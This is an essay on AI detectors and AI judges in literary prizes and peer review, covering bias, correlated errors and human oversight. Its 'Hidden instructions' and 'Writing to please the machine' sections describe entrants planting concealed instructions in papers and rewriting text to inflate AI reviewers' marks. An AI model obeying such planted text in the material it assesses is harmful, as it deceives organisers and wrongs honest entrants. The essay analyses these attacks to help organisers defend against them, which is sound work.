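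The main problem is that nobody knew how often Claude is wrong at this task. A detailed explanation makes a verdict more persuasive but not more accurate, since a model can explain a mistake just as fluently. Granta had published about 55 winning stories before ChatGPT existed, and it could have checked by asking Claude the same question about each of them. If Claude had also called ten of those "almost certainly" machine-made, its opinion of Nazir's story would have been very weak evidence.

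Vauhini Vara, who covered the affair for *The Atlantic*, used the archive in this way with the detector Pangram (Longreads, 2026). Pangram flagged none of the roughly 65 winning stories from 2012 to 2024, at five winners a year. That is much better evidence than a single answer from a chatbot. Still, a detector that wrongly flags 4% of human stories would have about a 7% chance of flagging none of 65, so the check can't establish a very low error rate. Stories that have been online for years may also be easier for a detector to classify correctly than new ones.

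*The Real Scandal Isn't That AI Wrote a Prize-Winning Story* (2026), an essay by D. W. Wilson, objects that Claude is a general-purpose chatbot, not a detector. Wilson's larger complaint is that Granta quoted it like an expert witness instead of offering its own reasoned judgement. Claude's answer gained authority as it spread. Within about a week of the prize announcement, O'Sullivan was describing it as the conclusion of "an internal review by Granta".

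A jury that asked a model which story deserved to win would likewise get a confident answer with plausible reasons. Unless it had tested the model on earlier rounds, it would not know how much weight to give that answer.

### Detectors as gatekeepers

Scanning every entry with an AI detector can wrongly flag honest writers. If people had written all 7,806 Commonwealth entries, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly label about 78 of them as machine-written, three times as many as the prize shortlists. At 0.1%, it would wrongly label about 8. The 1% rate is only an assumption, and an organiser should measure the rate on stories like its own entries.

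A detector can be right about most of the stories it flags and still produce many false accusations. Suppose a tenth of the entries were AI-written and the detector caught 90% of those. It would flag about 703 AI-written stories and 70 human ones, so ten out of eleven flags would be correct. A prize that disqualified every flagged entry would reject 70 people for something they hadn't done, and would never find out who they were.

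The alternative is to investigate each flag, which took the Foundation a month for five writers. No prize could do that for several hundred writers, but a prize could do it for a shortlist. At the same 1% rate, scanning 25 shortlisted stories would produce a false flag in about one year out of five. The organiser could then talk to the writer and look at drafts before announcing anything. But some AI-written entries would already have taken longlist places from other people.

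These calculations assume that errors are random, which may not be true. With a 1% error rate, chance alone would flag three or more of five human-written stories about once in 100,000 contests, so it can't plausibly explain Pangram's results for the Commonwealth winners. Either AI played a part in some of the stories, or the stories share a feature that the detector mistakes for a sign of AI. The Foundation's review supports the second explanation. If that is right, the detector would keep wrongly flagging the same kinds of writer.

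Kejera says that detectors are biased against people who write non-standard English, citing Stanford University research that tested an earlier generation of detectors. O'Sullivan says more broadly that the writers most at risk are those whose style happens to resemble AI prose. A prize that exists to find new writers from across the Commonwealth would need to know a detector's error rate for each region and for people writing in a second language, not just the average rate.

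Some organisers have already acted on detector results. In 2024, a poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore recalled its list of all eight winners after deciding that AI had generated three of the entries. The competition's review relied partly on two widely available detectors, Scribbr and QuillBot, according to Yu.

### The Caine Prize and its new rules

The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute in October 2026. Its $10,000 award had gone to "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram had classed the whole story as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the technology was biased against people writing about their own cultures, according to *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). He also rejected the suggestion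 that a change from his earlier style was suspicious, saying that writers can improve a great deal in five years.

The prize interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator examined the metadata of his drafts, the information a file stores about when and how someone edited it. The analysis covered four Word documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. On 11 November, a month after opening the review, the trustees confirmed the award, having found no evidence of generative AI. The Caine Prize's *Press* page says that detectors alone "are not a reliable basis for determining authorship".

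Drafts are better evidence than a detector's score because they show a story developing over time, and the writer can explain the changes. They aren't conclusive, since someone could copy out a machine's text by hand and revise it over several weeks. Drafts can also count against a writer. Yu notes that the Quebec publisher Boréal dropped a prize-winning novelist in October after an outside review reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of working documents. The novelist had denied that a machine wrote any sentence, and Boréal said it still did not know how much AI had contributed.

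Mutsaka's *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (2026) reports that the prize announced new measures along with its decision. For 2027, publishers must make a declaration about AI for every story they submit, and shortlisted writers must make their own. Judges will get guidance on raising concerns, and the prize will publish its procedure for reviewing them. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) adds that AI-generated text is ineligible even if a person has edited or rewritten it. Stories translated by AI are also ineligible, a rule that would by itself have excluded the winner of the Santa Barbara contest. Writers may still use grammar and spelling tools.

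The policy also requires the writer's consent before anyone runs a story through a detector for the prize, and writers who refuse can still enter. This meets the Commonwealth Foundation's objection to handing over work without permission. But the right to refuse does little to protect writers if judges treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, and it can't stop a journalist from scanning a published story, which is how both disputes grew.

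Canada's Giller Prize and Writers' Trust both bar AI-written books but largely rely on publishers to enforce the ban, according to Thompson (2026), in *Canada’s literary awards say publishers are in best position*. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller, says publishers work closely with their authors and are better placed to know. That makes sense for novels, which usually go through months of editing. A prize for unpublished stories has no publisher to ask, so it would have to ask the writers for drafts and notes, most practically once they reach the shortlist.

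## What AI judges favour, and how entrants can exploit it

Prizes ban AI-written entries partly because human judges may fail to recognise them. An AI judge might even prefer them to human-written ones. Language models have several preferences that have little to do with merit, and when one model reads every entry, each preference affects the whole competition. Entrants can also use the same model, or a similar one, to find out what the judge rewards.

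### Machine-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) was the first large experiment on whether language models prefer model-written text. It had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the final results, in which five models judged texts by the same five models. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so only 36% of the time. The models' preference was weaker for paper abstracts, at about 61% across all combinations of judge and writer.

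Żatuchin tested whether each model especially favoured its own writing. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, although the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about four points. The models seem to favour machine-written text in general, so an organiser can't remove the bias by choosing a judge from a different company than the entrants' model.

Those five models are now old, but *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer ones. It compared 100 human papers submitted to ICLR with 100 that an AI system wrote on the same topics. The AI system ran no experiments and instead reported the results it predicted as findings. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro all gave the machine-written papers higher marks on average, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10. At a pass mark of 6, the models would have accepted 56% to 71% of the machine-written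 papers and 47% to 49% of the human ones.

Human reviewers might not have noticed the invention either, but they didn't share the AI judge's preference. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI judge most favoured the machine-written paper and showed them to people with graduate training in computer science, without saying who wrote what. These readers preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the machine-written one in 10. This is weak evidence that people prefer human papers, because there were few judgements and choosing the most lopsided pairs made disagreement with the AI more likely.

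Experts and an AI judge disagreed much more in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compared literature reviews. The experts ranked the human-written reviews first, but the AI judge, a Qwen model, rated them 310 overall on the scale used in chess, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. On that scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten times out of eleven.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) offers some evidence against a special preference for AI text. It compared AI and human marks for 60 AI-aided and 480 human papers from ICLR 2025. The AI reviewers gave both groups higher marks than the human reviewers did, especially for weak papers, and AI-aided papers were more often weak. Among accepted papers, the AI reviewers treated the two groups alike. Leniency towards weak papers could explain why a model gives a poor machine-written paper nearly the same mark as a good human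 one, but not why the machine-written papers in Li and colleagues' experiment got higher marks.

People are also biased by who they believe wrote a text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters had little preference between unlabelled human and AI texts but were biased against texts labelled as AI-generated. A human jury that suspects that AI wrote an entry may therefore judge it too harshly.

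### Length, polish and good news

Earlier research found that language models favour longer answers, but length doesn't explain the results for papers. In Li and colleagues' study, the machine-written papers were shorter than the human-written ones and still scored higher.

Polishing the prose has a clearer effect. When Li and colleagues had a model rewrite 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the reported results, the average mark rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That increase would be enough to lift some papers above the pass mark.

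Some of this preference may be justified, because careful researchers often write clearly. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) had GPT-4o assess papers from 2024 finance conferences, then checked which ones appeared in the three leading finance journals within two years. GPT-4o's marks for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its marks for originality and significance did not. GPT-5's marks for correctness also predicted publication, while its marks for importance did not. Only about 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals, so the estimates are imprecise. Clear writing will also become a weaker sign of careful research as more authors use AI tools to produce it.

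Figures can raise the marks a model gives a paper without helping it find errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two open-weight models 165 papers from ICLR 2026, with and without figures. Figures raised one model's average marks by 0.5 to 0.9 points and the other's by 0.1 to 0.2, but both models found fewer planted errors when given the figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures that the model had not received.

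Li and colleagues also found that three AI judges gave papers about failures, risks or limitations lower marks than papers proposing new methods, by 0.31 to 0.48 points, even though human reviewers had marked them equally. They suspect that this results from training models to give positive responses. A funder that wants replications, audits or reports of failed approaches should check whether a model marks such work down before using its ranking.

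### Famous institutions and senior authors

Researchers can measure this bias by giving a model the same paper many times and changing only the author's details. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) did this with 252 ICLR papers and nine models, all of them small or now outdated. Every model favoured highly ranked universities, but by very different amounts. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite marked the version from the higher-ranked university higher in 25% of comparisons and lower in 7%. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B were 1.7% and 1.1%. All other comparisons were ties.

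Naming a strong university on a paper instead of a weak one changed the decisions of a model called QwQ-32B for about four or five papers in every hundred. The model accepted 21.4% of the papers it had otherwise rejected when the university was strong, and 17.5% when it was weak. It rejected 3.2% of the papers it had otherwise accepted when the university was strong, and 7.9% when it was weak. The models also favoured senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications at top venues over authors with none. Gender had smaller effects, and their direction varied between models.

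Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, ran a similar test with GPT-4o-mini and ten published papers from several sciences, collecting 402,500 responses. Papers attributed to less prestigious universities got lower marks for quality in every field. Prestige had a smaller and less certain effect on recommendations to reject. Showing any author's name and university, rather than none, reduced those recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter.

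Alharbi, by contrast, found no effect of affiliation. One model's average marks were 7.43 without names, 7.44 with famous universities and 7.38 with obscure ones, and the other's varied just as little. But these models gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same marks, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Since the models' marks barely varied with the quality of the paper, they were unlikely to vary much with affiliation either.

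More capable models may have the opposite bias. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), models played a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the poorer country, while two small models tended to choose the person from the richer one. Sharing a dataset is very different from judging a proposal, but an organiser shouldn't assume that a new model has the same bias as an old one.

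Human reviewers also favour prestige. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for those at top-ranked institutions. These studies did not compare people and models on the same papers, so it is unclear which favour prestige more.

Removing names helps with both, though imperfectly. Human reviewers often recognise established authors anyway. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them, because its training data had included earlier versions or media coverage. Anonymity should work better for unpublished stories. It is harder for grants, where the applicants' experience is often a criterion, but a funder could have the model assess the research plan separately, without the applicants' details.

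### The option shown first

When a model compares two entries, its choice can depend on which one comes first. In the 27 sets of comparisons for which Żatuchin had the necessary records, the share in which the model chose the first entry ranged from 11% to 92%. In the median set, order alone decided 40% of the comparisons, meaning that the model chose the same position again after the two entries swapped places.

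Order bias is the easiest to deal with. The organiser can run every comparison in both orders, as King and Worthington did, although this doubles the number of comparisons. AlDahoul and colleagues found that when models chose between people of different academic rank, order mainly affected the smaller models, so stronger models may need the precaution less. The bias doesn't arise when a model marks entries one at a time.

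### Why repeated runs are not a jury

The average of several judges' marks is more reliable than one judge's mark because judges make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The more similar their mistakes are, the less they cancel out.

Suppose each reader's mark differs from the one the entry deserves by an error that averages zero, with variance s² (the average squared error). Let r be the correlation between two readers' errors. If k readers add up their errors, the variance of the total has k terms of s², one for each reader, and k(k − 1) terms of rs², for the ways in which pairs of readers err together. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average error:

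s²[(1 − r)/k + r]

The first part shrinks as the jury grows. The second part stays the same, because it comes from errors that the readers share.

| Readers | Variance at r = 0.1 | Variance at r = 0.4 | Variance at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² | 1.00s² |
| 3 | 0.40s² | 0.60s² | 0.87s² |
| 10 | 0.19s² | 0.46s² | 0.82s² |
| No limit | 0.10s² | 0.40s² | 0.80s² |

Ten readers are about as good as five independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, but hardly better than one at a correlation of 0.8.

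Ten runs of one model will have highly correlated errors. Averaging their scores removes the random variation between runs, but if the model overrates polished prose, it will do so on every run, and the average will overrate it too.

Giving the model different roles doesn't seem to solve this. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in six real British grant proposals, then had a small model review them as a council of five characters, including a "Methodological Sceptic" and an "Impact Champion". The council did no better than a single ordinary review. Reviewing each proposal section by section did help, probably because the model had less text to process at once.

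### How similar different models are

Using models from several companies should vary the errors, but less than one might hope. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT and Claude models review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' marks correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human marks. For old Swedish grant applications, Sandström and Thelwall found an average correlation of 0.34 between models and 0.22 between the models and the experts' average mark.

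These correlations are between marks, and two judges can give similar marks because both are right or because they make the same errors. A rough calculation separates the two explanations for the ICLR papers. Human reviewers' marks have correlated at about 0.2 at recent ICLR conferences. If their errors are independent, that agreement comes only from recognising real quality. Real quality then accounts for about 0.11 of the models' correlation of 0.49, and the models' errors correlate at about 0.4, so ten different models would be worth little more than two independent readers.

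The true figure could be quite different. The sample was small, and human reviewers share some prejudices, so their errors aren't fully independent. Newer models agree with human reviewers more than the models in Baumann and colleagues' experiment did, which may mean that the newer models share fewer errors.

The written reviews were repetitive too. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase of that kind appeared in human reviews of even 1%.

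A conference can lose variety in its reviews without choosing to use AI, because reviewers may use it themselves. An AI detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. If two of a paper's four reviewers paste it into the same chatbot, the area chair has four reviews but fewer than four independent opinions. Baumann and colleagues also compared human and AI reviews on 8,015 papers that had both. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the average human mark was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, and the average AI mark 71% of the time. However, most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average steadier.

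### When several funders use the same model

A rejected applicant can usually try another funder, where different people will read the proposal. A second review corrects some of the first panel's mistakes, but far fewer if both funders use the same model.

Suppose five funders each use a screen that wrongly rejects one worthy proposal in ten. If their errors are independent, a worthy proposal has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing all five screens. If the errors follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8, the chance is about 1 in 36. If all five screens give identical verdicts, it is 1 in 10, and the same worthy applicants are rejected everywhere. The average miss rate is the same in all three cases, so no funder would see anything unusual in its own figures.

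Human panels also share some biases, such as favouring famous universities, so an entry is more likely to be rejected repeatedly than if panels judged independently. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are still less centralised than a model's, because they are spread across people with different expertise.

Models differ greatly in strictness. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. But two funders whose models differ this much may still reject many of the same proposals if each removes the lowest-ranked fifth.

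### Hidden instructions

An entrant can try to manipulate an AI judge by adding text to a document that the model will read but people will overlook. This can work because a language model receives the organiser's instructions and the entry together as text, and may treat a sentence in the entry as an instruction. In 2025, hidden instructions to give positive reviews were found in preprints, the versions of papers that researchers post online before peer review.

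This is plainly cheating, since the text's only purpose is to influence the judge without the organiser's knowledge. ICML's 2026 rules forbid it, and offenders face desk rejection. Hidden instructions still worked then. ICML's own organisers used them to catch reviewers who broke its AI rules, a method that depended on the reviewers' chatbots obeying the instructions. But a chatbot might follow a harmless request and ignore one to praise a paper, so this doesn't show how easily a current model would change its verdict.

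An organiser can at least detect hidden text by comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible on the page, or can exclude it by giving the model only the visible text. Neither method helps against a visible instruction, but a human reader could spot one.

### Writing to please the machine

Entrants can raise their marks without hidden text. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite each of their 60 papers in one go, guided by an AI review of the paper. The rewrites added no new experiments, and nobody checked them. This "paper laundering", as they call it, cost about $0.25 per paper and raised AI marks by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. They tried four versions of the rewriting request, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers, and with every reviewer, marks rose more often than they fell. The gains tended to be larger with GPT reviewers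 than with Claude.

Most of the changes were stylistic, such as adding cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". The more substantial edits mostly added invented content, including interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rewritten papers also became more similar to each other.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports larger gains from rephrasing only the abstract. Average ratings rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The strongest method succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper. Entrants don't need to know which model will review the paper, so keeping the choice of model secret is not much of a defence.

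Half a point can move an entry far up the ranking, because models tend to give most entries similar marks. In Lu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's overall marks averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. If rewriting added 4.5 points to an average paper's mark in that study, the paper would score higher than about 97% of the others.

An entrant can also test several drafts on an AI judge and submit the one that gets the highest mark. Baumann and colleagues used a single rewrite, so repeated testing would probably raise marks more. As entrants do this more, marks become a less reliable measure of the work.

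### Telling manipulation from revision

Many authors use criticism from an AI system to improve their work, which is no more dishonest than asking a colleague. Li and colleagues studied this by having a model revise human-written papers in response to AI reviews. The papers had all scored below 6 with all three AI judges, and their marks rose afterwards by 0.26 to 0.30 points. Some of this rise could be chance, because papers chosen for their low marks tend to score higher when marked again. But people who compared the versions judged that the revisions had fixed 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix.

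This procedure is almost the same as Baumann and colleagues' laundering, since in both cases a model rewrote the paper using an AI review. One team found mainly cosmetic changes, while the other also found real improvements. Neither a higher mark nor the author's use of AI shows whether a paper has really improved.

A change counts as revision if it makes the work better or more accurate for a human reader. An author revising in this sense considers the criticisms, fixes the valid ones and checks the new text. Keeping whatever raises the mark, without checking whether it is true, exploits the judge even if no rule forbids it. An organiser usually can't tell from the finished text which of these the author did, and Gal found the rephrased abstracts hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

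Organisers can do more by making this kind of writing less rewarding. Before using a model as a judge, they can have another model rewrite a sample of old entries and check how much the marks change. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to run such tests and keep easily manipulated systems out of acceptance decisions. Organisers can also put all entries into the same style before the model reads them. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which this reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Standardising style might suit grant proposals, but it would make no sense for stories, because judges also assess their style.

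Another option is to ask the model to point out specific errors, which people can verify, and give less weight to its overall mark. In Alharbi's experiment, telling the models to check the paper's claims against its results and figures raised the share of planted errors they found from 12% to 22%. That is still poor, but these were weak models. Entrants also can't easily use nicer wording to hide a number that contradicts a table.

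Using several models as judges offers only partial protection, since the rewritten papers gained marks from both GPT and Claude. Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Gal tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be harder to exploit. But entrants will have those models too, and in Baumann and colleagues' experiment the newer of the two rewriting models raised marks more.

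## Whether a human check on the machine works

Organisers who know that an AI judge has biases, or that entrants can manipulate it, usually have a person confirm or overturn the verdicts it recommends. But people can correct only the mistakes they notice, and noticing one can take as long as judging the entry from scratch. Organisers adopt AI to save that time, so they have a reason to keep the check quick, and a quick check easily becomes a formality.

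Technopolis Group's *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (2026) distinguishes between AI that informs a decision and AI that determines it. A person's signature on each verdict doesn't show which kind an organiser is using. As the University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out, by the time a case reaches the reviewer, the system may have interpreted it, selected what seems relevant and presented one action as the default.

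### Automation bias

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a well-known review of research on automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed people's uncritical acceptance of a machine's advice to how they divide their limited attention. The bias leads to errors of omission, as when a conference chair overlooks a fabricated result because the software didn't flag it. It also leads to errors of commission, as when a first reader confirms the software's rejection of a good story despite having the story to hand.

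The experiment closest to the first round of a prize took place at MIT Solve, a social-venture programme. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decide whether 48 real entries to a 2024 health challenge met a minimum standard. The screeners judged some entries without help and others with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, shown either alone or with written reasons.

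Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had the AI's recommendation. When the AI rejected an entry on a factual criterion, giving reasons did not significantly change how often screeners followed it. But on subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. The effects were similar for experts and volunteers.

The reasons were therefore most persuasive where screeners were least able to verify them. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that explanations generally help people much less than one would expect, and sometimes make matters worse. Length alone can also impress people checking someone else's judgement. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the researchers had lengthened without adding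 information.

The MIT Solve experiment doesn't show that the extra rejections were wrong. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that AI assistance brought reviewers' decisions closer to those of experts, and that novices benefited most. It also warns that the AI's persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. Deferring to today's models would probably do less harm than deferring to GPT-4, but reviewers who rarely see a model make mistakes may stop checking for them.

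### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

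Besides deferring too much to a machine, people may overrule it in the wrong cases. Giving them the authority to disagree doesn't help if they use it that way. American judges often overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, but they tend to do so in harmful ways, for example by detaining people whom the software recommended for release.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. Officials and vendors can point to the person who made the final decision, and that person, often quite junior, takes the blame. CRANE might have faced much less criticism if someone had glanced at each of its AI tool's rejections and approved them all, even though the same applicants would have lost.

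One reply is that the evidence for automation bias comes largely from people with little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of specialists doing tasks in their own field found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Green also acknowledges that in one case, child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the MIT Solve experiment used a real screening task, and its experts followed the AI about as much as the volunteers did.

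Checking a judgement about a text is also easier than checking a prediction about a person, because the checker can read the same story or proposal as the AI, while a judge can't observe whether a defendant will reoffend. This is a good reply to Green as long as the checker reads the text, but then the AI saves them little time.

Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could get approval to use the algorithm. A prize or funder could do something similar by publishing the results of a trial before its next call opens.

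### AI-assisted reviews at ICLR

Reviewers who use a chatbot are supposed to check its output, and area chairs are supposed to check the reviewers. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied how AI-assisted reviews affected decisions at ICLR 2024, which had both reviewers and area chairs. Using the detector GPTZero, and correcting for the reviews it flagged in years before ChatGPT, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews were AI-assisted.

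AI-assisted reviews gave marks 0.14 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than human reviews of the same paper. When the two marks differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. To estimate the effect on acceptance, the researchers paired papers on similar topics that had the same number of reviews and identical marks from all but one reviewer. The remaining review was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and borderline papers 4.9 points, so the area chairs evidently did not correct for the higher marks.

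The reviewers chose whether to use AI, so the generosity may have come from them rather than from the AI. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-modified text was more common in reviews by people who reported low confidence, and unsure reviewers may be more lenient even without AI.

The 2026 experiment at ICML avoids this problem because the organisers assigned the rules at random. They took papers whose authors had allowed reviewers limited use of AI and switched 1,686 of them to a complete ban. The switched papers had an acceptance rate of 27.0% and an average mark of 3.31 out of 6, compared with 26.5% and 3.32 for the 15,191 others.

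The result is not decisive, because many reviewers broke the ban. The detector Pangram classed 59% of sampled reviews of the switched papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the others. With a gap of only 22 percentage points, an effect like the one at ICLR would have changed a paper's average mark by about 0.03, too little for the experiment to detect. The acceptance rates are better evidence. Papers had nearly four reviews each, so the ICLR estimate implies that the switched papers' acceptance rate should have been 2 or 3 percentage points lower than the others', but it was slightly higher. The margin of error is about 2 points, so a smaller effect remains possible.

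### What the checker sees, and when

Organisers can change the order in which the person sees the entry and the AI's verdict. No published trial has compared all possible orders in a prize or grant round, but there is some evidence on each.

Checkers usually see the AI's verdict before making their own judgment. MIT Solve's screeners could see the recommendation as they worked, and the "la Caixa" checkers knew that most of the proposals they received were candidates for removal. This arrangement is the fastest and the most prone to automation bias. It also leaves no record of what the checker would have thought without the AI, so nobody can tell whether the checker agreed with the verdict or deferred to it.

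Alternatively, the person can judge the entry first, then see the AI's verdict and decide whether to change their mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with medical experts, who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. A more accurate AI would have produced a better balance. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Judging first evidently doesn't prevent automation bias, though it lets the organiser count and examine the switches.

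The organiser can go further and hide the AI's verdict until the person's mark is final. If the two disagree, a second person reads the entry, ideally without knowing which mark came from the AI. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from reviewers who can see each other's marks. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR reviews after authors had replied. Of the reviewers who had marked a paper below its average, 62.8% raised their mark, compared with 20.2% of those who had marked it above. Some of the harsher reviewers presumably had objections that the authors answered, but we would also expect this pattern if people move towards a visible consensus. Hiding the AI's mark removes the pressure to agree with it. A person still has to read every entry, so the saving has to come from using fewer human readers per entry.

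The safest arrangement uses AI only to challenge human rejections. People read every entry and decide which to reject, then the AI picks a few of the rejected entries for a second reading. If the second reader defers to the AI, a weak entry survives for one more round, which takes some reading time but eliminates nobody. In a prize like the Commonwealth's, with about 7,600 entries rejected before the longlist, challenging one rejection in twenty would mean about 380 extra readings. The organiser gets a better selection for slightly more work, but this won't help a prize that doesn't have enough readers for all its entries.

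Some review systems already use AI in a similar way, to question a reviewer's work instead of giving a verdict. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes an optional tool for reviewers in computational linguistics. Reviewers paste in the weaknesses they have found and get comments on their draft. The tool doesn't suggest scores and plays no part in decisions. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, argue for tools that support the steps of a person's own reasoning over tools that offer a finished answer to accept or reject. The ICLR trial suggests that AI feedback can make reviews more informative, but nobody has shown that it reduces wrong rejections.

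### Telling a real check from a nominal one

The time people spend on each entry is easiest to measure. Someone who confirms 30 rejections of 4,000-word proposals in an hour can't have read them. MIT Solve estimated that screening its 2,900 applications by hand in 2025 would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each, and its AI tool halved the total. Four minutes may be enough to check a short application against a minimum standard, but not to recognise an unusual idea in a long one. In the MIT Solve experiment, mouse tracking showed that screeners who engaged more with the AI's factual objections overruled them more often. This doesn't prove that attention caused the disagreement, since screeners who already disagreed may have been looking for support for their view.

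The share of verdicts that people overturn is harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeat domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that the officers may be right to trust the system or may be exercising little independent judgement. Overturning no verdicts for several months is a strong warning sign, but overturning many doesn't prove that the check is good, as the "la Caixa" rounds showed.

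An organiser can find out whether the human check works by mixing known good entries into the rejected pile. These could be entries that independent readers have already rated highly, as long as the checkers don't recognise them. Suppose checkers restore 30% of the entries they see. If they chose at random, they would also restore about 30% of the good ones, so the check adds something only if they restore a much larger share of those. Twenty such entries would be enough to reveal that a check hardly works, but not to measure precisely how well a good one works.

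Organisers can also require checkers to give written reasons, whether they confirm a rejection or overturn it. Useful reasons refer to something specific in the entry that the AI's summary leaves out. But a checker can now ask a chatbot to write them, and the ICML figures suggest that many would do so even if the organiser forbade it. Reasons are more convincing when the checker can discuss them with a colleague.

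### How much an audit sample can prove

Even careful checkers catch only what they recognise, so an organiser still needs to audit a sample of submissions to estimate what the whole process misses.

Suppose fresh readers assess 300 randomly chosen rejects and find none worth keeping. If a share p of all the rejects were good, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the organiser can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the rejects are good. For other sample sizes with no good entries found, dividing 3 by the number of entries read gives nearly the same upper limit as the formula. If the readers find one good entry among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

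In 2025, "la Caixa" removed 76 proposals. If people read all 76 and found no good ones, that would show that the round had lost nothing, but the screen's error rate in future rounds with similar proposals could still be as high as about 4%. At that rate, the screen would lose about three good proposals out of every 76 removed, or roughly a tenth of the good ones in a programme that funds about 30.

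Even if at most 1% of the rejected entries are good, a screen can have a high miss rate. Suppose a screen removed half of the Commonwealth prize's 7,806 stories, and an audit of 300 rejected stories found no good ones. The screen could still have removed nearly 40 stories that deserved one of the 200 longlist places, a miss rate of almost 20%. To show that it had removed no more than about 10, readers would have to go through roughly 1,000 rejected stories without finding a good one.

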